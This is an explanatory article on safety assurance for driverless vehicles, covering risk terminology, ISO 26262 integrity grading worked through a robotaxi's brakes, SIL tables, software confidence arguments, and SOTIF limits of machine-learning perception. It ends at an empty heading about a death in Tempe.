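# Safety Assurance and Functional Safety: What It Means to Prove an Autonomous System Safe Enough

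## What is being claimed when an autonomous system is called safe enough?

Functional safety is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions in electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, such as a dead sensor, a stuck relay or a bug in the control software. Its applications include railway signalling, emergency shut-down systems, medical devices and cars (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022). Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a whole system is acceptably safe in the setting where people will use it.

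Driverless vehicles have made assurance a matter for regulators as well as engineers. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two regulations falls under a 1958 treaty on vehicle approvals. United Nations (2026) told governments on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. In a March session report that accompanies GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair described rules that rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the company's organised safety processes, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. A manufacturer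 therefore has to defend its claim of safety to an authority, which decides whether to accept it.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how often something goes wrong while they are there, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

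*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) illustrates the sequence with a car and a pedestrian. Wherever the two share a road, there is a latent hazard that the car could hit the pedestrian. It becomes a hazardous event when the car does something dangerous, such as failing to slow down properly, while a pedestrian is nearby. If nothing brings the event under control, the pedestrian gets hurt. Each step has its own frequency or probability, and the risk depends on all of these and the severity of the injury.

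Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. In an example from the IEC, an accident kills one person about once in 10 years without protection. Engineers add a protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80, so the accident still kills one person but happens only about once in 800 years. That is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

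ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so engineers can call a system safe even though some risk remains. They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. They also warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean "protected from all hazards", and advise standards writers to avoid the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

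Nolte and colleagues contrast an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is tolerable, with a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is. One law dictionary they consulted defines "safe" as "out of harm's way", which leans towards the absolute notion. Taking "safe" in the absolute sense is a more serious misunderstanding for cars than for helmets. A car built to that standard would have to be too cautious to be useful as transport. Regulators who write rules with the absolute notion in mind leave developers legally exposed whatever they do, and may keep the technology off the road altogether.

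People who agree on the relative notion of safety still disagree about what counts as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, counts only physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, adds property, the environment and animals. Koopman and Widen want to go further, partly because emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in their way, a count that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt a person. But a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine to avoid a crash shifts risk to whoever is waiting for the fire engine. Nolte and colleagues reply that the old definition of risk can already handle this, provided "harm" includes damage to other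 things people value. Under either view, anyone reading a company's safety claim needs to check which harms it covers.

### Systems that act on their own

An autonomous system senses, decides and acts without a person directing each action. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, write that such systems are hard to assess because their behaviour depends heavily on the situation and because parts of their software, typically those produced by machine learning, are hard to interpret.

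In road vehicles, the relevant autonomous system is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a supervising driver. Many cars on sale can steer and hold their speed for long stretches but do not have an ADS. The UN's regulation on driver assistance (EUR-Lex text) distinguishes assistance systems from an ADS by the driver's role. A driver using an assistance system remains responsible throughout. Only an ADS lets the driver disengage, because only an ADS can handle every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain without further input.

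The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions the system is designed for: which roads, what speeds, what weather, what light. Any safety claim about an ADS applies inside its ODD. This restriction was modest for older machines because a human operator enforced it. A pilot, for example, is supposed to stay on the ground in extreme weather. Koopman and Widen observe that a vehicle without a driver has to enforce the restriction itself. It must refuse trips that would take it outside the ODD, and it must respond acceptably safely when conditions change suddenly and put it outside anyway.

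### A property and an activity

*IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the general functional safety standard IEC 61508, gives the example of an electric motor with a thermal sensor in its windings and a protective device that uses the sensor to cut the power before the motor can overheat. Functional safety here concerns whether the device works when the motor gets hot, and how dependably. Standards grade the required rigour in "integrity levels". IEC defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". It is a property that the motor and its cut-out either have or lack.

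ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the subject, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A bridge can be sound, and a car's electronics free of dangerous faults, without anyone having checked, but assurance exists only once somebody has gathered the grounds and set them out for others to examine. The scope of ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for automated driving that appears in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, reflects this distinction by covering both "achieving and demonstrating" safety.

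The claims also differ in breadth. ISO 26262 concerns harm from malfunctions, and Koopman and Widen point out that it rests on the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. This is fairly reasonable for a brake controller but much less so for software that has to identify a half-hidden shape at the roadside, because that software can run exactly as its programmers intended and still get the answer wrong. Engineers call this kind of limit in specification or performance a functional insufficiency, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) identifies it as a gap in ISO 26262.

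Safety assurance does not replace functional safety. ISO 26262 itself requires a safety case, which concludes that the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems have achieved functional safety. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) shows how the group began with guidelines, published in 2019, restricted to that safety case, then turned to what an argument for highly and fully automated vehicles would need. Evidence about malfunctions forms one branch of this broader argument, and other branches cover what the vehicle does when nothing has broken. The broader case is still limited to particular conditions. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary of automated driving, ties the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment", so a good case for one city's streets does not automatically apply to another's.

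Much of the evidence in either kind of case comes from verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether the system and its specification meet people's needs in real use. If a delivery robot's specification doesn't mention wheelchairs, the robot can pass every verification test and still block the pavement for a wheelchair user. Only validation could reveal this problem before it affects the public.

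### Why "prove" cannot mean what it means in mathematics

The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to supply documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. These documents are not proofs in the mathematical sense. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if the truth of all its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Logic can establish that a safety argument is valid, but whether its premises are true depends on facts about streets, weather, sensors and people.

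The list of those facts is never complete. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet over its life, and that engineers can reduce this uncertainty but never eliminate it. They add that this difficulty is not only due to machine learning, since a hand-programmed vehicle on the same roads would face it too. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in an open work yard. If a type of moving object turns up that the engineers never considered, a robot's evasive manoeuvre can be wrong even if the robot carries it out exactly as specified.

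Engineers can prove some things about the software itself. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, examine one such property, pointwise robustness. A classifier is robust at an input *x*, such as a camera image, if it gives the same label to *x* and to every input in a neighbourhood η of very slightly different inputs. This property is precise, and tools exist to verify it. But it covers only one image and its near neighbours, and nobody can list in advance all the images that a car's camera will record. Engineers also have no principled way to choose the size of η, and the usual mathematical distance between two images is a poor guide to how different they look to a person. Methods that aim at more general guarantees need a full specification of correct behaviour. Perception has no such specification, because nobody has a formal definition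 of what a pedestrian looks like. More powerful proof tools would therefore be of limited help, because engineers would still not know what to prove.

Rare events pose a different problem, because even ten years without an accident reveal little about the true rate. If the protection against the accident that should happen once in 800 years is really ten times worse, the true interval is 80 years. Assuming accidents strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 99% with the 800-year interval and about 88% with the 80-year one. A large fleet gathers experience much faster than one machine, but Bloomfield and colleagues still doubt that evidence from trials and road experience can support a safety claim by itself.

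A proof about a program holds only for that program, and a software update may mean that an ADS runs a different version next month. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) separates static assurance, which rests on evidence from development, from dynamic assurance, which concerns whether the system still meets its safety requirements as it runs and conditions change. The UN draft summarised in law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reflects a similar concern. It requires manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and learn from them. Nolte and colleagues go further, saying it should be possible to ground the whole fleet on evidence of a severe underestimate of risk, until the company has fixed the problem.

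To "prove" an autonomous system safe enough, then, can mean something closer to proof in a courtroom, with reasons and evidence good enough to act on and assumptions stated openly.

### How safe, how safe must it be, and how sure?

People who argue about whether driverless cars are safe enough are often arguing about different things. Some are arguing about how safe the cars are, meaning the rate at which they will cause harm on the roads where they drive, whether or not anyone knows that rate. Others are arguing about how safe the cars must be, which is a decision about how much harm society will accept. Engineers write that decision down as an acceptance criterion. Still others are arguing about how sure anyone can be, which depends on the evidence.

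An example with invented numbers shows how a system's actual safety, the evidence for it, and the level of risk people accept can differ. Suppose a city accepts one serious injury per 10 million kilometres. Company A's cars cause one per 20 million, but A has driven only 100,000 kilometres and has little other evidence. Company B's cars cause one per 5 million, and B's data are so thorough that nobody disputes the figure. A's cars are safe enough, but nobody can show it yet, while B's are known to fall short. More testing would strengthen A's case without changing its cars. If the city decided to accept one injury per 4 million kilometres, B's cars would become safe enough, also without any change to the cars.

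ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary formally defines a claim as a statement that sets limits on the value of some property, and separate limits on the uncertainty about whether the value falls within them, under stated conditions and for a stated duration. Public statements rarely include all of these elements. "Our cars are safer than human drivers" makes a comparison but omits the conditions and the strength of the evidence. Standards do not always define "safe" either. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 leaves the definition to whoever writes the safety case.

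Not everyone separates risk from confidence. *What's Really Different with AI?*, by Nolte and colleagues, treats doubt about whether a safety claim holds as a kind of residual risk, based on a general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This view is coherent, and it usefully counts ignorance against the developer. But it also implies that Company A lowers the risk of its cars by completing more test reports, even though the cars haven't changed. It seems better to say that the cars were already that safe and that people now have more reason to believe it.

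### A taxi and a pedestrian crossing

All of these questions arise when a driverless taxi carries a passenger along a city street with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Nobody is in the driver's seat or supervising the drive. At the limit, the taxi covers about 14 metres every second. Ahead, a person has stepped off the kerb and is walking across a marked pedestrian crossing. The street is inside the taxi's ODD, so the ADS has to notice the person, judge where they are going, and slow down or stop in time to let them cross. The company that runs the taxi says that its fleet does this, and everything else that driving on such streets involves, at an acceptable level of risk.

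## What does functional safety show, and how?

The taxi might hit the person on the crossing because something in it has malfunctioned, such as a sensor, a power supply or the brake controller's software. Engineers address such malfunctions mainly through the standard IEC 61508 and its adaptation for road vehicles, ISO 26262, first published in 2011. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) reports that the car industry has widely adopted ISO 26262, although the standard was not written with driverless cars in mind.

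### Random and systematic failures

The central idea in IEC 61508 is the safety function, an action equipment must take to stop a particular hazard from causing harm. Engineers specify what the function must do and how dependably it must do it. In an example from IEC, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must cut the risk by a factor of 150. The timing and pressure come from a hazard analysis, and the factor comes from comparing the risk without the valve to the risk people will tolerate.

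The required dependability falls into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the following bands of dangerous failures per hour for functions that run continuously or act often, such as braking. The last column converts these rates into years of non-stop operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
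| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Pilz's *IEC 62061*, which covers the related standard for machinery, has the same figures for SIL 1 to SIL 3. For functions that are seldom needed, such as an emergency shut-down, the bands apply to the chance of failure each time the function is needed. That chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4.

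Rates like these make sense for parts that degrade. Solder joints crack and transistors burn out, and a manufacturer that has sold millions of such parts can estimate how often. Engineers call these random hardware failures. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, notes that nobody can eliminate them because all electronics fail eventually. Designers therefore have to detect them or limit their effects.

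A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a mistake, for example in the specification, the code or the maintenance instructions. A coding mistake is present in every copy of the product from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Making the parts more durable doesn't prevent these failures.

Mistakes of this kind cause many accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, and traced the main cause of each to a stage of work. According to IEC's summary, 44% came from the specification, 20% from changes after the equipment entered service, 15% from design and implementation, 15% from operation and maintenance, and 6% from installation. The sample is small, but almost two-thirds of the failures were built in before the equipment entered service. IEC explains SILs as a response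 to this problem. Designers in the 1970s had concentrated on random hardware failures, but had to address systematic ones as systems grew more complex.

The numbers in the table still apply only to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains. For systematic faults, the SIL determines how strict the development process must be. A higher SIL requires stricter methods of specification, design and verification, and reviewers who are more independent of the people whose work they check.

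### Grading the taxi's brakes

Work under ISO 26262 starts with an item definition. It describes a vehicle-level function, its limits and its interactions with its surroundings, but not how hardware and software will carry it out. In the taxi example, the item is the braking system, whose function is to slow the vehicle when the ADS requests it. Schildbach warns that defining a whole automated vehicle this way is much harder, because the number of requirements grows very quickly and may even become infinite.

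The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways the function could malfunction, such as no braking, weak braking or unrequested braking, and combine each with the situations in which it might happen. One resulting hazardous event is the taxi losing its brakes while a person is crossing ahead. The engineers then rate the event for severity, exposure and controllability.

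Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car that hits a pedestrian at up to 50 km/h can kill them, so the event is rated S3.

Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the brakes fail, because the analysis assumes the failure has happened. *Safety Concepts for future Electromechanical Brake Systems* (Schrade, 2024) lists the usual thresholds, including E4 for a situation that takes up more than 10% of operating time. A city taxi easily spends that much of its day on streets where it may have to brake for someone.

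Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the people involved could avoid the harm. C2 means 90% to 99% of average drivers could avoid it, and C3 means fewer than 90% could. Suppose an attentive driver could usually steer around the person or use the parking brake. The rating would then be C2.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Schildbach's simple method is to add the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

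| Loss of braking on demand | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| No driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Removing the driver raises the grade even though the brakes, the street and the pedestrian are the same. The ISO definition of controllability covers anyone involved, so a pedestrian who jumps out of the way also counts. But the driverless taxi would keep its C2 rating only if at least 90% of pedestrians could do so.

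In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue that a driverless vehicle should get some credit for its own fallback, such as a backup system that brings it to a safe stop. They would rate the fallback on how often it succeeds in time, for a stated type of fault under stated conditions. A plan to pull over onto the hard shoulder, for instance, is little use where the shoulder is blocked. The rating would serve as supplementary evidence and would not change the official classification. They also warn against counting the same fallback twice. If the taxi's backup brake has already given it a better controllability rating, and therefore a lower ASIL, its engineers can't normally count that brake again as the measure that satisfies the ASIL.

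The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Schrade collected published ASILs for partial loss of braking and found that, for gentle braking of up to 2.44 m/s², they ranged from A to D. Engineers can also lower an ASIL, deliberately or not, by describing situations too narrowly. A taxi spends much of its day braking for pedestrians but very little of it doing so at dusk, in rain, on a bend, so the narrower situation would get a lower exposure rating. ISO 26262 forbids a level of detail that leads to an "inappropriate lowering of the ASIL", but people can still disagree about what is inappropriate.

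To make his ratings less subjective, Schrade used data from a fleet of cars on how often and how hard drivers brake, and assumed C3 throughout. Loss of gentle braking came out as ASIL D, while loss of hard braking generally got a lower grade, largely because drivers seldom brake hard. An ASIL reflects how often a situation arises as well as how bad the outcome would be, so losing hard braking can get a lower grade than losing gentle braking even though hard braking matters most in an emergency.

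An ASIL also doesn't measure how much risk will remain. Under IEC 61508, engineers determine how much a function must reduce the risk and, separately, how dependable it must be. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 combines the two. The paper finds that this worked for driver assistance, but separates them again for automated driving because the technology is so new.

### What ASIL D demands of the design

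The analysis produces a safety goal, here perhaps "the taxi shall not lose braking when the ADS requests it", rated ASIL D. Engineers break the goal down into requirements for the system, and then for its hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. If two redundant elements can each meet a requirement, engineers may give each a lower grade, such as ASIL B for each of two brake channels, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Schrade illustrates the danger of insufficient independence with the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's external power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators and batteries, which were all in the basement.

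Driver assistance can often switch off when it detects a fault, because the driver takes over. Schildbach observes that ISO 26262 was written mainly for such functions, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep working after a fault. The law already requires brakes to keep some of their stopping power after a fault. In Schrade's comparison of rules in the EU, the US, China and India, a car must be able to slow at more than 6.43 m/s² with its brakes intact, and at more than 2.6 m/s² on one of its two brake circuits. From 50 km/h, an automated taxi that barely met these figures would need about 15 metres to stop with intact brakes and 37 metres on one circuit, not counting any delay before the brakes take effect. Its designers have to decide whether 37 metres is short enough for a street with pedestrian crossings.

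For random hardware faults, ASIL D comes with numerical targets, and Texas Instruments and Schrade list the same values:

- **Failure rate:** random hardware faults may violate the safety goal at a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers write this as 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.
- **Single-point fault metric:** at least 99%. This is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that is left after subtracting faults that would violate the goal on their own, with no safety mechanism to catch them.
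- **Latent fault metric:** at least 90%. Of the remaining failure rate, this is the share that does not stay hidden. A dead backup channel that nobody notices until the main channel fails is a latent fault.

An invented example shows how the targets work together. Suppose the parts of the taxi's brake electronics have a combined failure rate of 800 FIT. The single-point metric allows 1% of this, or 8 FIT, to go uncaught. Of the other 792 FIT, the latent metric allows 10%, or about 79 FIT, to stay hidden. A hidden fault does harm only if a second fault occurs too. The formula Schrade gives estimates how often this happens by multiplying the hidden rate, the detected rate and the vehicle's operating life. With a life of 10,000 hours, which ISO 26262 uses as an example, the result is about 0.6 FIT, and the total of 8.6 FIT meets the target. But a taxi that works 5,000 hours a year for ten years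 has a life of 50,000 hours, which raises the total for the same electronics to about 10.8 FIT, above the target.

These targets encourage designers to use self-checking hardware. Schrade's reference values for the share of processor faults caught are 60% for a processor that tests itself in software, 90% for one with a watchdog (a timer that reacts if the processor stops responding properly), and 99% for a pair of cores that run the same program in lockstep so that a circuit can compare their outputs.

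Software has no such target. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes how standards instead use tables that match each integrity level to methods, techniques and management processes. Redundancy helps software less than hardware because, as Schildbach notes, separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors. Engineers also have to stop less critical programs from interfering with the brake software. If several programs share a control unit, all must meet the highest ASIL among them unless the designers can show that they can't overwrite each other's memory or delay each other.

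Engineers then verify the system, starting with its smallest parts and working up to the whole vehicle. In some tests they introduce faults on purpose, for example by cutting power to one brake channel to see whether the other takes over in time. Finally, an assessor who did not do the work judges whether the item has achieved functional safety.

### Does a careful process make failures rare?

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states the assumption behind the software part of ISO 26262, which is that developing software rigorously enough can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Nobody measures a failure rate for the taxi's brake software before it goes on the road, so the safety case depends on this assumption and on how the company developed the software.

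There is a reasonable argument for the assumption. If most failures begin as mistakes in specification, design or later changes, as in the British incidents, then careful reviews, and records that trace every line of code back to a requirement, should prevent many of them. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn this into mathematics. Checks on documents and code can't measure how often a program fails, because they mostly don't involve running it. But they can raise confidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Let *p* be the probability that the program is free of such faults, and *q* the chance that it fails on any one demand if it isn't. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is

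*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as *n* grows, because a fault-free program never fails. Suppose that *q* is 1 in 10,000 and the brake software faces 100,000 demands. If the software certainly contains a fault, the chance that it never fails is about 1 in 20,000. If engineers are justified in being 95% confident that it has none, the chance is about 95%.

Rushby and colleagues rely on experience to cover the other 5%, where the program does have a fault. A new type of aircraft starts with a small fleet, so certifiers only need confidence in its first few months of flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction about a larger fleet over the next few months, and so on. Rushby and colleagues believe this is the first scientific explanation of why software certification works in industries such as commercial aviation. In that industry, the most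 critical software has to meet 71 assurance objectives, while the least critical of the four graded levels has to meet only 26.

*p* is difficult to estimate, and Rushby and colleagues had no measured values for it. They proposed asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail for a given reason, or counting past systems that never had, and they acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses. Comparing failure rates under different standards would not work, because good safety-critical software fails too rarely to show a difference. The argument also suits small programs better than large ones, since a brake controller could plausibly have no dangerous faults, but this is much harder to believe of all the software in an ADS. If *p* is close to zero, the formula gives almost no reassurance over a long service life.

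Adler and Klaes criticise the standards for neither stating explicitly how effective their software measures are nor offering a way to measure it. When a company replaces hand-written code with machine learning, the old tables no longer fit, and nobody can check whether the new methods are as good as the old ones. They add that common image classifiers and similar models get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong even after developers apply many good practices, which is far worse than the SIL 4 band. The comparison is rough, since a car's camera captures a pedestrian in many successive images and one wrong label need not cause a crash. But it shows that good practice in machine learning does not by itself produce failure rates close to those in the tables.

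The people who write the standards are cautious too. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the US military's system safety standard, which describes working out the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best". IEC 61508, as quoted in PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, defines "systematic capability", the grade a component gets for its protection against systematic faults, as a measure of confidence. A high grade for software therefore indicates how much confidence its development justifies, not an observed failure rate.

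Schildbach writes that engineers can't test software as exhaustively as hardware, so they widely agree that the development process matters most for its quality. ISO 26262 lets a company skip that process for a component with a long enough record in the field, but for ASIL D the record must show less than one incident per billion hours, which a new ADS cannot offer. Schildbach concedes that the failure rates in the standard are higher than people would accept in automated vehicles. At the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet of 100,000 taxis that each ran 5,000 hours a year would have about five dangerous brake failures a year from hardware alone. But he says these rates are development goals, and that finished systems fail far less often. In a passage that Schrade quotes, ISO 26262 states that its hardware failure rate has no "absolute significance" and is useful for comparing designs.

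Schildbach gives no data for his claim about finished systems, and the industry's experience comes mostly from cars with simpler software and a driver who could step in. That experience is a good reason to keep the process, since nobody has a better way to prevent design mistakes, but it is weak evidence for any particular ADS failure rate.

### What compliance establishes

If the taxi complies with ISO 26262, its makers have searched methodically for ways its electrical and electronic systems could malfunction and graded the danger of each. They have designed the hardware so that its estimated rate of dangerous random failures meets the standard's targets, and developed the software with the rigour that the danger grade requires. An independent assessor has agreed that they did so. This justifies confidence that malfunctions will seldom put anyone at unreasonable risk, although for software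 that confidence is not based on a measured failure rate.

All of this still assumes, as Koopman and Widen pointed out, that the specified behaviour is itself safe. ISO 26262 may later cover some of that behaviour. Bley and Conrad report in *Functional Safety vs. SOTIF* that a working group for the third edition, due in 2027, is looking at how to include elements of safe performance when nothing has failed. Under the current edition, the taxi's brakes can meet every ASIL D requirement while its perception software, running exactly as written, mistakes the person on the crossing for a shadow, so the ADS never requests braking.

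## Why can a system with no fault still be unsafe?

When the taxi mistakes the person on the crossing for a shadow, nothing in it has malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 does not cover the error. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind. It defines safety of the intended functionality, often shortened to SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

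A functional insufficiency can lie in a system's specification or in its performance. ISO (2022) gives the example of a cruise control that drives too close to the car ahead because its specification has an incomplete rule for following distance. Another system can't handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. Performance insufficiencies are technical limits, such as sensor range or processor speed.

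Either kind of insufficiency can stay harmless for years until particular circumstances, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activate it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the misidentification, and the insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the perception software.

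### How the taxi misreads the crossing

Suppose the sun is low, the road is wet, and the person on the crossing is wearing a dark coat. Together these form the triggering condition. The taxi's perception software is poor at telling dark figures from shadows in strong glare, so it labels the person a shadow. The planning software correctly ignores shadows, so the taxi keeps its speed.

Brakes that barely meet the legal minimum stop the taxi from 50 km/h in about 15 metres. If the person steps out 40 metres ahead and the ADS requests braking after half a second, the taxi stops with about 18 metres to spare. If the software instead takes two seconds to correct the label, the taxi has only about 12 metres left to brake and hits the person at about 22 km/h. An engineer who tested every component afterwards would find each within its specification.

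A second sensor might have prevented this. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, doesn't depend on the contrast between a coat and a wet road. If the taxi also had lidar, the camera's error would cause harm only if the lidar, or the software that combines the two, also fell short. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for an insufficiency that is dangerous only in combination with others. As with redundant brakes, the second sensor helps only if the two don't fail in the same circumstances.

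### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the taxi, the areas might contain scenarios like these:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Low sun on a wet road hides a person in a dark coat | A person crosses in plain daylight |
| **Unknown** | A person carries a large mirror across, and nobody at the company has thought of this | A person crosses on a new kind of scooter, and the taxi yields anyway |

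Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. When they know about a hazardous scenario, they can improve the system, for example with a better sensor, or restrict where and when it operates. The company could keep its taxis off wet roads when the sun is low. This would make the service less useful, and the taxi would need a reliable way to detect that the sun is low. ISO also lists handing control to a person, but that option is mostly unavailable to a taxi with no driver. After the change, engineers verify sensing, planning and braking, then the whole system. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to the known, not hazardous area.

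Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and long periods of driving. ISO suggests setting a validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a stated number of hours. A successful run helps engineers estimate the risk from undiscovered scenarios, but it can't show that none remain. The 2022 standard replaced a 2019 version, and one of its main additions was a chapter on what companies should do after vehicles go on sale, because customers' driving will reveal scenarios that testing missed.

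### Why machine learning makes this harder

For a conventional brake controller, engineers can usually write down the right output for every input. They can't do this for camera images of a street because, as Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out, there is no formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled examples. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a week of discussions among specialists in safety and machine learning. It notes that safety requirements refer to what things mean, while a network recognises an object as a collection of pixels, and that there is no settled way to translate between the two. A requirement such as "yield to pedestrians" doesn't tell an engineer which pixel patterns must count as a pedestrian.

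The gap can produce errors that no human driver would make. In the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020), Simon Burton of the car-parts maker Bosch describes how a few carefully placed stickers can make a camera system read a stop sign as a 70 km/h speed limit.

Training data largely determine what the network does. If few of the images show people pushing bicycles or sitting in wheelchairs, the network may handle such people badly, and a reviewer won't find the problem by reading the code. The network also gives an answer for every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and Troubitsyna and colleagues call the verification of such answers an unsolved challenge.

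A network tends to handle worst the cases its developers have seen least, so rare inputs can dominate the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that 999 out of every 1,000 pedestrians look ordinary, and the taxi misses one in 100 million of them. The other one looks unusual, and the taxi misses one in 1,000 of these. Over a billion encounters, it misses about 10 ordinary pedestrians and 1,000 unusual ones. That is only about one miss per million encounters, but 99% of the misses come from 0.1% of the encounters. If there are a thousand equally common ways to look unusual, fixing how the network handles one of them prevents only about one in every 1,010 misses.

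Better machine learning helps, but Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that it can't solve the problem alone. Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in its surroundings. A network that misses a pedestrian in one image may cause no harm if it detects the pedestrian in the next. Even a more accurate network may be dangerous if the planning software reacts badly to its few errors.

### Standards for AI and driverless vehicles

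Three later documents build on this approach. ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions in those parts and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. Its most distinctive addition is that developers have to treat a dataset much like a component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For the taxi, they might require images of people in dark clothing in low sun, then check that the dataset contains enough of them. The document also covers retraining and re-approval once a vehicle is in service. ISO explains that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on helping each project build its own safety argument.

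ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole automated driving system, from design to after deployment. It applies to Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which handle their own fallback. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, including the robotaxis then on the road.

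UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), starts from the safety case and covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current third edition added self-driving trucks, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023). The standard lists topics that a safety case must address. According to its scope statement, reproduced by GlobalSpec (2023), these requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists.

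All three ISO documents are still first editions, and ISO has marked them all for revision. It marked ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### The death in Tempe

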